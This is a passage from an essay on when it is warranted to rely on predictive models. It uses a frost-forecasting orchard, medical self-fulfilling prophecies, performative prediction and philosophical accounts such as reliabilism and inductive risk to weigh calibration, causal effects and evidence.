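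The grower can run this test on her existing record by giving more weight to the dry nights it contains. The result is only as reliable as that part of the record. With 20 dry nights, the true chance of frost on them could be anywhere from 12 to 54 percent. She can't use reweighting to simulate the effect of the neighbour's wall, because her record has no nights with the wall in place. Similarly, FourCastNet's reduced data contained no Category 5 storms, and reweighting could not have added one.

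This is why a model's passing a test for one kind of shift is little evidence that it will handle another. The model that tolerates any share of dry nights up to 60 percent costs the grower 140,000 if the wall goes up, even if that share stays at 25 percent. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the model did fairly well with a change of ocean and badly with a change of strength. Freiesleben and Grote discuss a model that detects COVID-19 in X-ray images. If it does equally well on images from several makes of scanner, a hospital has more reason to trust it with a new scanner, but those results don't show how it would do with younger patients or a new variant.

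Deliberate attacks are another kind of shift. By adding noise too faint for a person to see, an attacker can make a model classify a photograph of a harmless mole as cancer with high confidence. Tests on ordinary photographs, however varied, would not reveal this, because the attacker looks for the particular change that fools the model. Freiesleben and Grote report that known defences tend to work only against certain attacks, and that some may make the model less accurate on ordinary images. A developer may therefore have to choose which shifts to protect against, and the right choice depends on where people will use the model. Attackers are unlikely to target a frost model, but loan applicants have a reason to manipulate a model that screens their applications.

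## When acting on a forecast changes the outcome

Heating saves the fruit but doesn't affect whether frost comes, so the grower can compare a forecast of 0.7 with the weather even on nights when she acted on it. Doctors often can't make this comparison. If a model forecasts that a patient will probably die, he may live because the doctor responds with stronger treatment, or die because she decides that treatment would be futile. The theorem about acting on calibrated forecasts assumes that responding to a forecast doesn't change the outcome.

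### Forecasts that change their own target

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a forecast performative when acting on it influences the outcome it predicts. Its example is a bank that charges risky applicants more interest, which makes them more likely to default. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats this as a distribution shift caused by using the model, unlike the shifts caused by the dry spring and the neighbour's wall in the last section.

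Suppose 15 percent of a group of applicants default at the standard interest rate. The bank raises the interest rate in line with the forecast, and the higher rate adds one percentage point to the default rate for every four points of forecast risk. A model fitted to the old data forecasts 15 percent, and once the bank acts on that, 18.75 percent default. The bank refits the model, which now forecasts 18.75 percent, and 19.7 percent default. With further refitting, the forecasts settle at 20 percent, which matches the default rate they produce.

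The final model is calibrated, and refitting no longer changes it. But only 15 percent of the same people would have defaulted if the bank had charged them the standard interest rate, and the bank can't learn this from the model's record.

Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. Let D(θ) be the distribution of cases that results from using a model with settings θ. The model with settings θ\* is stable if

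E[loss of θ\* on D(θ\*)] ≤ E[loss of θ on D(θ\*)] for every θ,

and optimal if

E[loss of θ\* on D(θ\*)] ≤ E[loss of θ on D(θ)] for every θ.

To test whether a model is stable, we compare it with other models on the outcomes that occur while it is in use, whereas to test whether it is optimal, we judge each model on the outcomes that would occur if that model were used instead. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated refitting leads to a stable model if forecasts affect outcomes weakly enough and the loss function is suitably curved. In the bank's case, a change in the forecast moves the default rate by only a quarter as much, so each refit reduces the gap between the forecast and its stable value to a quarter of its previous size.

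Forecasts can also defeat themselves, as when drivers avoid a road because an app predicts a traffic jam. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible for this reason. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can always find calibrated forecasts, however outcomes react to them. His method reuses procedures that keep a forecaster calibrated even when an opponent chooses the outcomes. These procedures work here because outcomes that react to forecasts are no harder to handle than outcomes chosen by an opponent.

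The resulting forecasts may be useless, though. To adapt Perdomo's example, suppose depositors watch a forecast of whether their bank will fail. If the forecast is 0.5 or less, the real probability of failure is 0.01 higher than the forecast, and otherwise it is 0.01 lower. A forecaster who picks at random between 0.5 and slightly more is calibrated on average, but her squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible here. A forecast of 0 or 1 would have an error of only 0.01, but the bank would almost certainly survive after a forecast of 0 and fail after a forecast of 1. A forecaster who cared only about accuracy would have no reason to prefer 0. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, distinguish learning a pattern from steering it, and a forecaster can earn an excellent record by doing either.

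### A forecast that comes true because doctors act on it

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical cancer centre that gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the centre wants to treat fewer people. It builds a model that forecasts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and then treats only the patients with a good forecast, on the assumption that the side effects are worthwhile for those who will live longest.

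Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they get poor forecasts. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The centre therefore withdraws radiotherapy from the patients it helps and continues to give it to those it doesn't. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, the centre treats patients whose forecast is above 0.5.

| Tumour | Patients | Forecast of survival | Survivors if all get treatment | Survivors under the new policy |
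|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 100 | 0.6 | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing | 100 | 0.4 | 40 | 20 |
| All | 200 | | 100 | 80 |

The new policy causes 20 more deaths among the 100 patients with a poor forecast, raising the total from 60 to 80, but most measures of the model's accuracy improve. Discrimination (how often a survivor had a higher forecast than a patient who died, with ties counting as half) rises from 60 percent to 71 percent. Even the Brier score improves, from 0.24 to 0.22.

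A calibration check does detect the change, because only 20 percent of patients with a forecast of 0.4 now survive. But van Amsterdam and colleagues note that researchers check calibration much less often than discrimination. Refitting the model, the usual response to poor calibration, can also make things worse. If the centre refits it to the new data, the model will forecast 0.2 for fast-growing tumours, doctors will continue to withhold treatment, and survival will stay at 20 percent. The model will then be calibrated and stable, and its record will give the centre no reason to reconsider.

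Suppose instead that the centre treats anyone whose forecast is above 0.3. If one model forecasts 0.4 for patients with fast-growing tumours, the centre treats them and 40 percent survive. If another forecasts 0.2, the centre doesn't treat them and 20 percent survive. Each model is calibrated to the outcomes that result from using it, so the centre can't use calibration to choose between them.

Accuracy can therefore improve when acting on a model's forecasts does harm and worsen when it does good. Suppose 100 untreated people have a 0.4 risk of a heart attack and another 100 have a 0.1 risk. Doctors start giving the high-risk group a cholesterol-lowering drug that halves their risk. The drug prevents 20 heart attacks, but the model's discrimination falls from 70 percent to 60 percent because the two groups' risks are now closer. A hospital that judged the model by its discrimination might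 withdraw it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this could also change how we interpret disappointing results such as those for Epic's sepsis model in Michigan, though they don't test the idea.

Their proof covers a simple setting. The model uses one yes-or-no feature, which splits patients into two groups, and the mix of patients stays the same. The hospital used to treat everyone or no one, and it now treats only the group whose forecast is above a threshold. Only one group's treatment changes, so discrimination rises if the group with the higher forecast starts to have the outcome more often or the other group starts to have it less often. Whether that rise is good or bad depends on which group's treatment changed and whether the outcome is desirable.

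In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised discrimination, in some cases by more than ten percentage points, even when treatment effects were moderate. The simulations can't show how often this happens in real hospitals, but doctors do make this kind of decision. For example, they use the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

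### Calibrated before and after

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated both on the historical data and after doctors start using it, its use has not changed the outcome it forecasts. Calibration here means that the model's forecast for each group equals that group's survival rate. Since the forecast stays the same, a model calibrated under both the old and new treatment policies implies that each group's survival rate is also the same under both. Either the group's treatment didn't change, or the treatment made no difference to its survival.

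This proof also assumes that the mix of patients stays the same and that the two groups have different forecasts. If several groups shared a forecast, outcomes could improve in one and worsen in another without affecting calibration. Even within one group, "no difference" applies only to the average. If radiotherapy saved some patients with fast-growing tumours and killed an equal number of others in that group, withholding it would change who died but leave the survival rate at 40 percent.

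The grower's model stays calibrated when she uses it, since heating has no effect on frost, and it saves her 40,000 per 100 nights. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model that stays calibrated isn't useful for treatment decisions. Their theorem's condition holds in the orchard, but the conclusion doesn't follow because they measure benefit and harm only by the outcome the model forecasts, and the grower's benefit is in fruit and fuel. The same can happen in medicine. If radiotherapy did nothing for survival in either group, the centre's new policy would leave survival and calibration unchanged while sparing 100 people the side effects.

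The result would apply to the orchard if the model forecast fruit damage instead of frost. If it gave a 0.7 chance of damage on 20 nights, based on seasons without heaters, the grower would heat on all 20 and lose no fruit. The forecasts would then look badly wrong because her heating had prevented the damage. A careless grower could create the same problem with a frost model by hanging her thermometer among the heated trees.

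### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas raised a similar problem about government policy. Economists had estimated relations from past data, such as the one between inflation and unemployment, and used them to predict what new policies would do. Lucas argued that these relations depend on people's expectations, which change when the policy changes. For instance, firms may hire more people when prices rise unexpectedly, but if a government raises inflation every year to create jobs, firms will come to expect it and the extra hiring will stop. Perdomo considers the problem of performative forecasts central to this critique.

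Suppose a government wants to compensate growers for frost damage and estimates the cost from past losses. The grower heats on the 20 nights with a forecast of 0.7 and loses fruit on 8 of the other 80, so the government expects to pay for 8 frosts per 100 nights. If it covers half of each loss, an unprotected frost costs her 2,500 instead of 5,000. Her action threshold rises to 0.4, but she still heats on the same nights, so the estimate is right. If it covers three quarters, a frost costs her only 1,250 and her threshold rises to 0.8, so she stops heating and loses fruit on all 22 frosty nights. The government then has to pay 82,500 instead of the 30,000 it budgeted.

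The past relation between frost and damage was accurate and would have stayed so without the scheme. Lucas likewise accepted that economic models could forecast well in the short run, but denied that this was evidence about the effects of a new policy. His critique doesn't imply that every policy change makes old data useless, as the half-compensation scheme shows. To tell the two schemes apart, the government needs to know both how much fruit growers have lost and why they heat. Many economists responded to Lucas by trying to model people's goals and constraints directly, though these models can also be wrong.

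### What will happen and what would happen

The cancer centre's model answered the question "What share of patients like this one survive under our current practice?" To decide whom to treat, the centre needed to know how many would survive with treatment and how many without it. If *Y*₁ is survival with treatment and *Y*₀ is survival without it, the benefit for patients with features *x* is

P(*Y*₁ = 1 | *X* = *x*) − P(*Y*₀ = 1 | *X* = *x*).

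The centre should treat a patient when the improvement in their chance of survival is worth the side effects and the cost. Because it had treated everyone, its records showed how likely patients were to survive with treatment, but not without it. Forty percent of patients with fast-growing tumours survived with treatment. The records would have been the same whether 20 percent or 60 percent would have survived without it, so a model's accuracy on them, however high, can't show which is true. Withholding treatment would lead to 20 more deaths per 100 patients in the first case and 20 fewer in the second.

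A calibrated forecast can even lead a doctor to make a worse decision when she would have chosen well without it. *2-Step Agent* (2026) gives an example in which a patient's outcome is a health reading plus the treatment's effect times the dose. A doctor expects the effect to be about 1, so she plans to treat. Her patient has a reading of 1, and a perfectly calibrated model forecasts an outcome of 2. Past patients received an average dose of 1, so the forecast is consistent with an effect of 1. But the doctor wrongly believes that the average was −1, or one unit below the usual level. She therefore concludes from the forecast that the effect is −1 and withholds a treatment that would have helped. If she had known the actual average dose, the same forecast would have led her to treat.

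The grower relies on causal knowledge as well as a forecast. In her cost table, she assumes that heating prevents all the damage, which she couldn't have learned from any frost forecast. A decision always requires an estimate of what would happen under each action. A forecast is enough only when the action doesn't affect the event and the user already knows what each action would lead to if the event occurs.

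Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend models that estimate the effects of treatment. Fitting one requires either large randomized trials or records in which researchers can account for every important reason why some patients got treatment and others didn't. For example, if doctors had given radiotherapy mainly to their strongest patients, the treated patients would have lived longer than the untreated ones even if radiotherapy did nothing.

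### Trials of a model's use

A trial can also directly measure the effect of using a model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomized trial, in which researchers choose at random which doctors or other caregivers get access to the model and then compare their patients' outcomes. Randomizing by doctor makes sense because a doctor who has learned from the model may treat all her patients differently. In the radiotherapy example, about 50 percent of patients would survive with doctors who didn't have the model and 40 percent with doctors who did. Researchers could see from this difference that using the model was harmful, even if they didn't understand the model or know how radiotherapy works.

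Comparing outcomes before and after a hospital adopts a model is cheaper, but other policies may have changed at the same time. Accuracy checks don't measure the effect on patients, yet Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI centred on predictive performance. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) argues for evaluating predictions as interventions when people use them to make decisions.

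Trials can also measure effects on the people who use the model. In *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, Ratti and Zuchowski describe a trial with 80,033 women screened for breast cancer. Researchers randomly assigned each woman's scans either to two human readers or to one human reader with an AI system. The first results, published in 2023, showed similar cancer detection rates in both groups and a much lower staff workload with the AI system. Testing the AI system alone on old scans couldn't have shown how readers would work with it.

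The case for testing AI like drugs goes back to a 2019 article by the philosopher Alex John London. Doctors prescribe many drugs without fully understanding how they work, because trials have shown that they are effective. London argued that we could accept opaque AI models on the same grounds. Ratti and Zuchowski accept the comparison as a source of ideas but doubt that the methods carry over unchanged. A drug works only at certain doses and for certain patients, and a trial helps to find those limits. Whether a model works also depends on its users' training, the hardware, how staff collect the data, and what the model is used for. A trial showing that a model is useful for advising doctors doesn't show that it would be safe to let it make the decisions.

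A drug keeps the same formula after its trial, but developers may retrain a model every few months, and the new version may lead doctors to treat different patients. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in survival from 50 to 40 percent, researchers would need nearly 400 patients in each arm and would have to wait six months to see who survived. They would need more patients if those with the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes. Repeating the trial for every update would be impractical, so somebody has to judge which updates are small enough for the old result to still apply.

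Some decisions can't be tested in a trial. A central bank, for example, can't randomly assign half of its economy to a different interest rate. Where a trial is possible, a model that benefits patients on average can still harm some of them, just as a model that is calibrated overall can be miscalibrated for a particular group. A hospital that reads a favourable trial also has to judge whether its own doctors would use the model as the doctors in the trial did, because the result depends on how those in the trial used the forecasts.

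## What makes reliance warranted

A trial, a track record and knowledge of physics can each give someone a reason to rely on a model, but none of them guarantees that the next forecast will be right. If reliance required certainty, nobody could rely on anything, as Hume's problem of induction shows. Philosophers have therefore tried to say what a user needs instead. Three cases help compare their answers.

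One is the orchard model, a simple formula. We assume its forecasts have been calibrated over several hundred nights in this orchard that its makers didn't use to fit it. The grower also knows why clear, calm evenings lead to frost.

Another comes from Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*. An imaginary hospital trains a model to detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays, taking images of infected patients from one public collection and images of uninfected patients from another. The collections happen to differ in how much space appears above the patients' shoulders, and the model learns to use that difference and does very well in tests. Vandenburgh based the case on DeGrave and colleagues' 2021 study of real models.

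The last is a deep neural network whose frost forecasts for a coastal plain have been well calibrated over 5,000 nights. It is opaque, meaning nobody can explain how its millions of internal numbers combine to produce a forecast. A grower in a mountain valley now starts using it.

### A reliable process

In 1979 the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. On this view, known as process reliabilism, the believer doesn't have to understand the process. Perception is the best argument for this view, since people knew by looking that a door was closed long before anyone understood how the eye works.

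*Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) repeats Richard Feldman's example of an expert and a novice who both correctly identify a rare bird. The novice is guessing, so only the expert's belief is justified, even if she can't say exactly how she recognised the bird. The paper compares her to a network trained on millions of bird pictures, and argues that people who accept the outputs of opaque models are already reliabilists in practice.

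A forecast of 0.1 is neither true nor false, so for forecasts the natural counterpart of reliability is calibration. But a process can have a high success rate while ignoring the case at hand. *Reliabilist Justification (or Knowledge) as a Good Truth-Ratio* (Adler, 2005) gives the example of a factory where exactly one in every thousand widgets is known to be defective. Smith stamps every widget "OK" while playing a video game, and is right 999 times in 1,000. Jones tests each widget carefully with a detector, and is right 997 times in 1,000. Smith is more reliable, but he would have stamped a widget "OK" even if it had been defective. Adler concludes that only Jones can know that a particular widget is sound.

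Smith offers to bet that he is right whenever he and Jones disagree, and he would usually win. In a million widgets, Jones rejects 997 of the 1,000 defective ones and 2,997 good ones, so three quarters of the widgets she rejects are fine. But she lets only 3 defective widgets through, while Smith lets through all 1,000. If shipping a defective widget costs more than about three times as much as throwing away a good one, the factory should prefer Jones.

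A reliabilist might reply that Smith is entitled only to a partial belief, of strength 0.999, that each widget is sound. Adler answers that this doesn't explain why Jones may believe without reservation even though she makes more mistakes. The reliabilist's reply works better for forecasts, because a forecaster never has to believe anything without reservation. Smith is like the forecaster who gives a 0.22 chance of frost every evening. His 0.999 is calibrated but has no resolution, and a reliabilist can require both calibration and resolution.

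Reliability that the user can't see is harder to deal with. Suppose the neighbour's untested frost app happens to contain an excellent model. On the simplest version of reliabilism, his beliefs about frost are justified, although he has no more reason to trust this app than one that produces random numbers.

Evidence can also undermine a belief without changing the process that produced it. In *Reliabilism and Defeat*, Una and Bianca measure a temperature on Mars with a reliable thermometer, and both believe the result. Bianca then measures again and gets a different result. Both women formed their beliefs by the same reliable process, but only Bianca now has a reason for doubt. Goldman's own version allows for this by also requiring that no other reliable method available to the person would have led them to give up the belief. That seems right, but it makes justification depend partly on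 what else the person could have found out.

### Reliable over which cases?

Dragonflies find water by looking for polarised light. Smart and colleagues point out that oil polarises light even more strongly, so dragonflies land in pools of oil and get stuck. This way of finding water is reliable around ponds but not around oil pools, so a reliabilist has to say which places count when judging whether it is reliable.

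Earl Conee and Richard Feldman argued in 1998 that reliabilists had no principled way to choose which description of a process determines whether a belief is justified, an objection known as the generality problem. Any belief results from a process that fits many descriptions, each with its own success rate. Tonight, for example, the air is dry and the orchard model forecasts a 10 percent chance of frost. Frost has followed 10 percent of all such forecasts but 30 percent of those made on dry nights. The grower's process is therefore well calibrated if we describe it as "using the model" and badly calibrated if we describe it as "using the model when the air is dry". If we add so much detail that only tonight fits, the process is either always right or always wrong, and every true belief counts as justified.

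Some reliabilists answer that the right description comes from psychology or ordinary language, since people usually agree on whether somebody saw something, remembered it or guessed. That doesn't help here, because a grower who reads a forecast off a screen does the same thing whether the night is dry or moist.

Statisticians face the same difficulty, known as the reference class problem. The philosopher Alan Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), divides it into two. The metaphysical problem is what the probability of frost tonight really is, if different classes of nights give different figures. Hájek dissolves it by treating conditional probability as basic. The probability of frost given a forecast of 0.1 can differ from the probability given that forecast and dry air without conflicting with it, just as a town can be at different distances from two cities.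 The epistemological problem is which figure should guide the grower, and Hájek concedes that this problem remains.

Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. But a narrower class has fewer cases, and 20 dry nights with a forecast of 0.1 are too few for the grower to judge whether to heat. She might instead look for a class that no further detail would split into groups with different frequencies. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) points out that nobody could verify with finite data that a class meets this requirement, because it covers every possible way of dividing the cases.

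Stefan Buijsman has proposed a solution with AI systems in mind. An image classifier may be right about nearly every photograph people give it but wrong about most of the images someone could make by colouring pixels at random. It is unreliable across the full set of possible inputs, but people can surely still learn from it. As Grote and colleagues summarise the proposal, a process needs to be reliable only over cases similar to the present one, provided the range of those cases is wide enough that a correct output isn't an accident.

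The difficulty is defining "similar". Two of Vandenburgh's examples show why comparing the data isn't enough. If a patient stands a few centimetres to one side, the situation has hardly changed, but the X-ray may differ at almost every pixel. If a hacker replaces a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of an infected patient's, the pixels are identical but the situations are very different.

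Whether the grower in the mountain valley can rely on the model depends almost entirely on which similarities matter. Her evenings may have the same temperatures as evenings on the plain, but cold air may flow differently after dark. That difference is important if the model's errors change with it, but she would need outcomes from the valley to find out. If she had enough of those, she could check the model's calibration there directly.

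### Signs of reliability

Even a grower who knew which cases to count would need a way to tell whether the model was reliable in those cases. Computational reliabilism, which Juan Durán and Nico Formanek presented in 2018 as an account of computer simulations, is an attempt to provide one. Grote and colleagues list its four safeguards: formal checks and tests against data, tests under varied conditions, a history of successful and unsuccessful use, and the judgement of experts. Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, applies the approach to machine learning and gives more weight to debate among scientists. He compares machine learning models to microscopes. People trust a microscope because its makers used the laws of optics, its users have training, and other scientists can challenge what those users report.

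To show that accuracy isn't enough, Durán discusses a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs and reported an accuracy of about 95 percent. When they retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, which suggested that the original result wasn't due to overfitting. Durán argues that nobody could be justified in calling a person a criminal on this basis. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network used no research on either.

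He contrasts this with BenevolentAI, a system that draws on biomedical research. Scientists used it to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for Covid-19, and other scientists could compare the suggestion with known biology. Critics warned that the drug might harm patients with weak immune systems. The researchers largely agreed, and laboratory tests then supported their view of the drug.

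Durán's example of the faces may prove less than he thinks. He doubts that the network would stay accurate on a larger and more varied set of photographs. If its accuracy dropped, a better test would reveal this without any theory of crime. If it stayed accurate, people could use it to predict who had a conviction, but not to conclude that criminality shows in the face. Background knowledge seems most important when people want to draw a further conclusion from a prediction.

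Grote and colleagues object that the safeguards presuppose a field in which people already know how to use such models well. In criminal justice, for example, people dispute how much judges should rely on risk scores, so a history of use and expert approval may show only what people have got used to. Computational reliabilism may then presuppose what it is supposed to provide. Durán admits that he has no rule for weighing the indicators or settling conflicts between them. He replies that they are provisional, depend on the context, and are the best that fallible people can do. That is a fair defence of using the indicators as a checklist, but they are most useful when they all agree.

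Durán has also changed his account of the reliability that the indicators are evidence of. An earlier draft, *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, treated reliability as the frequency of good results. He now prefers to treat it as a propensity to give good results over an appropriate range of cases. This allows him to say that a bad model with a lucky record was never reliable. But somebody still has to choose the range, which is the generality problem again.

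Durán uses IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, to argue that a system may be reliable in one setting and not in another. Durán reports that Watson succeeded in the United States, although journalists found that many of the claims for it were exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or nearly matched the local doctors' best judgement, though this disagreement doesn't prove that Watson was wrong.

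### What past performance leaves out

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that past performance alone does not entitle scientists to rely on deep learning. The record of deep learning in general doesn't justify relying on a particular network, because nobody knows how many attempts failed and one network's success is little evidence about another's. The remaining evidence is the particular network's results on new data, but Duede argues that even excellent results may not last. Many networks can do equally well in tests and then behave differently in use. Also, in many fields, unusual cases are rare individually but common together, so a test can include only a few of them.

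Duede argues that scientists have more than a track record to justify relying on other tools. A mercury thermometer works because heat makes mercury expand, whether or not anyone understands why. A simulation follows equations that people chose and can defend, and an expert can give reasons for a claim. A deep network has no direct physical link to what it predicts, and nobody can state the rules it has learned, so its users can't tell where it will stop working. Duede still thinks scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, and that part of the justification may come from experimenting on the networks themselves.

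His argument from unusual cases is weaker than it looks. Imagine 10,000 kinds of unusual night, each with a one in 100,000 chance of occurring on any given night, so that about one night in ten is unusual. A record of 1,000 nights would include about 100 unusual nights and miss about 99 percent of the kinds. But nearly every one of those 100 nights would be the first of its kind in the record. If the model forecast them well, that would be good evidence that it can handle new kinds, as long as the nights keep coming from the same distribution. The record can't show how the model would do on one particular kind of night it doesn't include, which matters if that kind could be disastrous.

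The argument from equally successful networks is stronger, because two such networks may differ as soon as conditions change. For example, the versions of FourCastNet differed on strong storms.

Instruments may also differ less from neural networks than Duede suggests. He notes that astronomers relied on telescopes, and improved them, before anyone had worked out the optics. They learned the telescopes' limits by testing. A fixed network always gives the same output for the same readings, but how those readings relate to frost can change. A thermometer can mislead in the same way if somebody hangs it near the heaters. The difference seems to be one of degree. A user can check the few conditions that affect a thermometer, but a network with thousands of inputs may depend on more conditions than anyone can list. The 5,000 nights of calibrated forecasts on the coastal plain are probably a good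 enough reason to rely on the network there, but Duede's argument fully applies in the valley.

### Right for the wrong reason

Vandenburgh argues that people should trust a model only if they are in a position to know that its outputs are correct, and that a reliable model can fail this test. Someone who looks at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time has a true belief and a good reason for it, since clocks are usually right, but she doesn't know the time. Vandenburgh thinks the X-ray model may leave its users in a similar position.

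The extra requirement is safety. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false. In terms of possible situations, let *d*(*w*, *w*′) measure how much situation *w*′ differs from the actual situation *w*. The belief is safe if it is true in every situation *w*′ in which the person still holds it and

*d*(*w*, *w*′) < ε,

where ε sets the limit of what counts as nearby. A minute later, the clock would still have shown 8:14, so the belief about the time wasn't safe.

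We can apply this to the X-ray model by replacing the lungs in an infected patient's image with healthy ones and leaving the space above the shoulders as it was. If the model still predicts Covid, its correct prediction for the original patient was unsafe. DeGrave and colleagues ran a similar test, combining healthy lungs with backgrounds from Covid patients, and found that real models did worse on the altered images.

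Safety also depends on where people use the model. Vandenburgh describes a model that detects Covid well but mistakes SARS for it. Where SARS is very rare, this hardly matters. In a hospital with many SARS patients, even correct Covid diagnoses are unsafe, because a patient with the same result could easily have had SARS. He compares this to Goldman's example of a driver who sees a real barn in an area full of fake barn fronts. The driver is right only because he happened to look at one of the few real barns.

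A model can meet this requirement and be safe even if it uses an irrelevant feature. Vandenburgh gives the example of a model that has to report whether *x* is 0 or 1. It computes *x* + 0.3*xy*, where *y* is also 0 or 1, and reports 1 if the result is above 0.5. The irrelevant *y* can change the sum but never the answer. A model also doesn't have to resist every attack an opponent could invent, only those that are likely where people use it.

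Taken literally, though, safety would rule out most uses of a weather forecast. After a forecast that gives frost a probability of 0.1, the belief that there will be no frost could easily be false. A defender of the safety condition could reply that the grower needs a safe belief about the probability of frost rather than about whether frost will occur. Her belief that frost follows about a tenth of such forecasts is safe if the model could not easily have been badly calibrated.

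Some actions probably don't require knowledge, either. Vandenburgh supports his view with a legal example about a company that runs 80 percent of the buses in a city. That figure alone doesn't justify a court in holding the company liable for a crash, but an insurer could reasonably use it to set a premium. The grower is more like the insurer, since she makes the same decision many times and bears the losses herself. A doctor is more like the court. Smart and colleagues argue that when a model's outputs have serious consequences for people, its users need a moral justification as well as a reliable process, and that the moral justification has to come from human procedures around the model.

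### Does the user have to understand the model?

Durán doesn't think users need an explanation of how a model works. The X-ray case suggests they do, because an explanation would have revealed that model's fault. But a full account of how Wu and Zhang's network classified a face would not show that the face belonged to a criminal, and the bird-watcher and the early astronomers did well without understanding their methods.

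The available explanations have limits too. Some tools highlight the parts of an image that most affected an output, but Duede notes that they describe only how a model responds near one particular input, and that researchers have found them fragile. Vandenburgh treats a suspicious explanation as a reason to test the model on altered images, not as proof of a fault.

Understanding a model seems to matter most in conditions its record doesn't cover, as with the orchard model's correction for snow. Someone with a long record from her own conditions needs much less understanding. The grower in the valley has neither a local record nor an explanation, and the record is probably easier to get.

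### Adequate for what?

The philosopher Wendy Parker argues that people should judge a model by its adequacy for a particular purpose, not by how accurate or realistic it is in general. Adequacy depends on how well the model represents the world, and also on who uses it, how, and in what circumstances. This view is useful because it explains why the same model can deserve different verdicts for different purposes. Smith's method, for example, is adequate for estimating how many widgets customers will return but useless for finding the defective ones.

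Stating the purpose can also reduce how much evidence a user needs. The 80 nights with a forecast of 0.1 are enough for a grower with a threshold of 0.2, but not for one with a threshold of 0.05.

A model can forecast accurately and still be unsuitable for a particular decision. Durán mentions a model of pneumonia risk, described by Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that rated patients with asthma as low-risk. This was accurate for past patients, but doctors had treated those with asthma differently because of their condition. A hospital could use such forecasts to estimate how many patients would die under its current practice, but using them to decide whom to send home would be dangerous.

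The weakness of Parker's approach is that it gives users a standard but no way to check whether a model meets it. Knowing whether the network is adequate for deciding when to heat in the valley is as hard as knowing whether it is calibrated there. A model's purpose can also change without anyone noticing, as when a hospital buys a model to plan staffing and doctors begin using it to choose treatments. Parker's view at least implies that the new use needs its own evidence.

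### How much evidence is enough

Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that because evidence never proves a hypothesis, scientists have to judge when the evidence is strong enough to accept it, and that this judgment depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. People should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the risk of accepting a false hypothesis, or rejecting a true one, inductive risk.

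The orchard costs show how this works. Let *q* be the probability, on the grower's evidence, that the model is still calibrated. If it is, following it saves her 40,000 over 100 nights compared with heating every night. If cold air has started to collect among the trees, following it costs 40,000 more than heating every night. If these are the only possibilities, she should follow the model when

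*q* × 40,000 > (1 − *q*) × 40,000,

which means when *q* is above 0.5. If a failure would also lose her a contract worth 320,000, the right-hand side becomes (1 − *q*) × 360,000, and *q* has to be above 0.9. Her evidence about the model is the same in both cases, but it may be sufficient only in the first.

Heather Douglas extended the argument in 2000 to decisions that scientists make long before they reach a conclusion. In one of her examples, pathologists examining slides of rat livers to find out whether dioxin causes cancer disagreed about the borderline slides. Counting those as cancerous risks needless regulation, while not counting them risks harm to the public. A developer may face a similar choice with a frost record, and the grower may never learn of it. Suppose that on 4 of the 80 nights after a forecast of 0.1, the temperature was so close to the damage point that the thermometer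 couldn't show whether there was a frost. If the developer counts those nights as frost-free, the record shows 8 frosts. If not, it shows 12, and the interval for the true rate runs from about 8 to 25 percent, which is no longer entirely below the grower's threshold.

Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let others weigh the consequences. A batch of vaccine might be safe enough for animals but not for children, so no single decision to accept it as safe would suit both uses. Stakes also seem to bear on action and not on belief, since frost doesn't become more likely when the fruit is worth more. Calibrated forecasts fit Jeffrey's view well, because a grower and a road crew can apply different thresholds to the same 0.1 probability of frost.

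Rudner anticipated this reply, pointing out that someone who reports a probability of 0.1 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.1. Jeffrey's defenders can answer that the grower may be uncertain about that too, and the calculation with *q* shows how she could account for her uncertainty. But nobody attaches a probability to every doubtful slide or thermometer reading, so Douglas's argument still holds. High stakes shouldn't change how likely the grower thinks frost is, but they are a good reason for her to check the model for longer and for the developer to take more care over doubtful nights. Grote and colleagues likewise note that the drop in accuracy users can accept when they move a model to new conditions depends on how harmful its errors would be.

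### Where the verdicts differ

| Account | Orchard model | X-ray model | Network in the valley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process reliabilism | Justified | Justified where the shortcut works | Justified if the network is calibrated there |
| Reliability over similar cases | Justified, except perhaps on dry nights | Depends on whether a different posture counts as similar | Depends on whether the valley counts as similar to the plain |
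| Computational reliabilism | Justified | Not justified | Not yet |
| More than past performance | Justified, because the physics is known | Not justified | Not yet |
| Safety | Safe belief about the probability | Unsafe | Safe only if the network could not easily fail there |
| Adequacy for purpose | Adequate for a threshold of 0.2, not shown for 0.02 | Inadequate for diagnosis | Not shown |
| Inductive risk | Enough evidence at these costs | Too little, since errors endanger patients | Enough only if a failure would be cheap |

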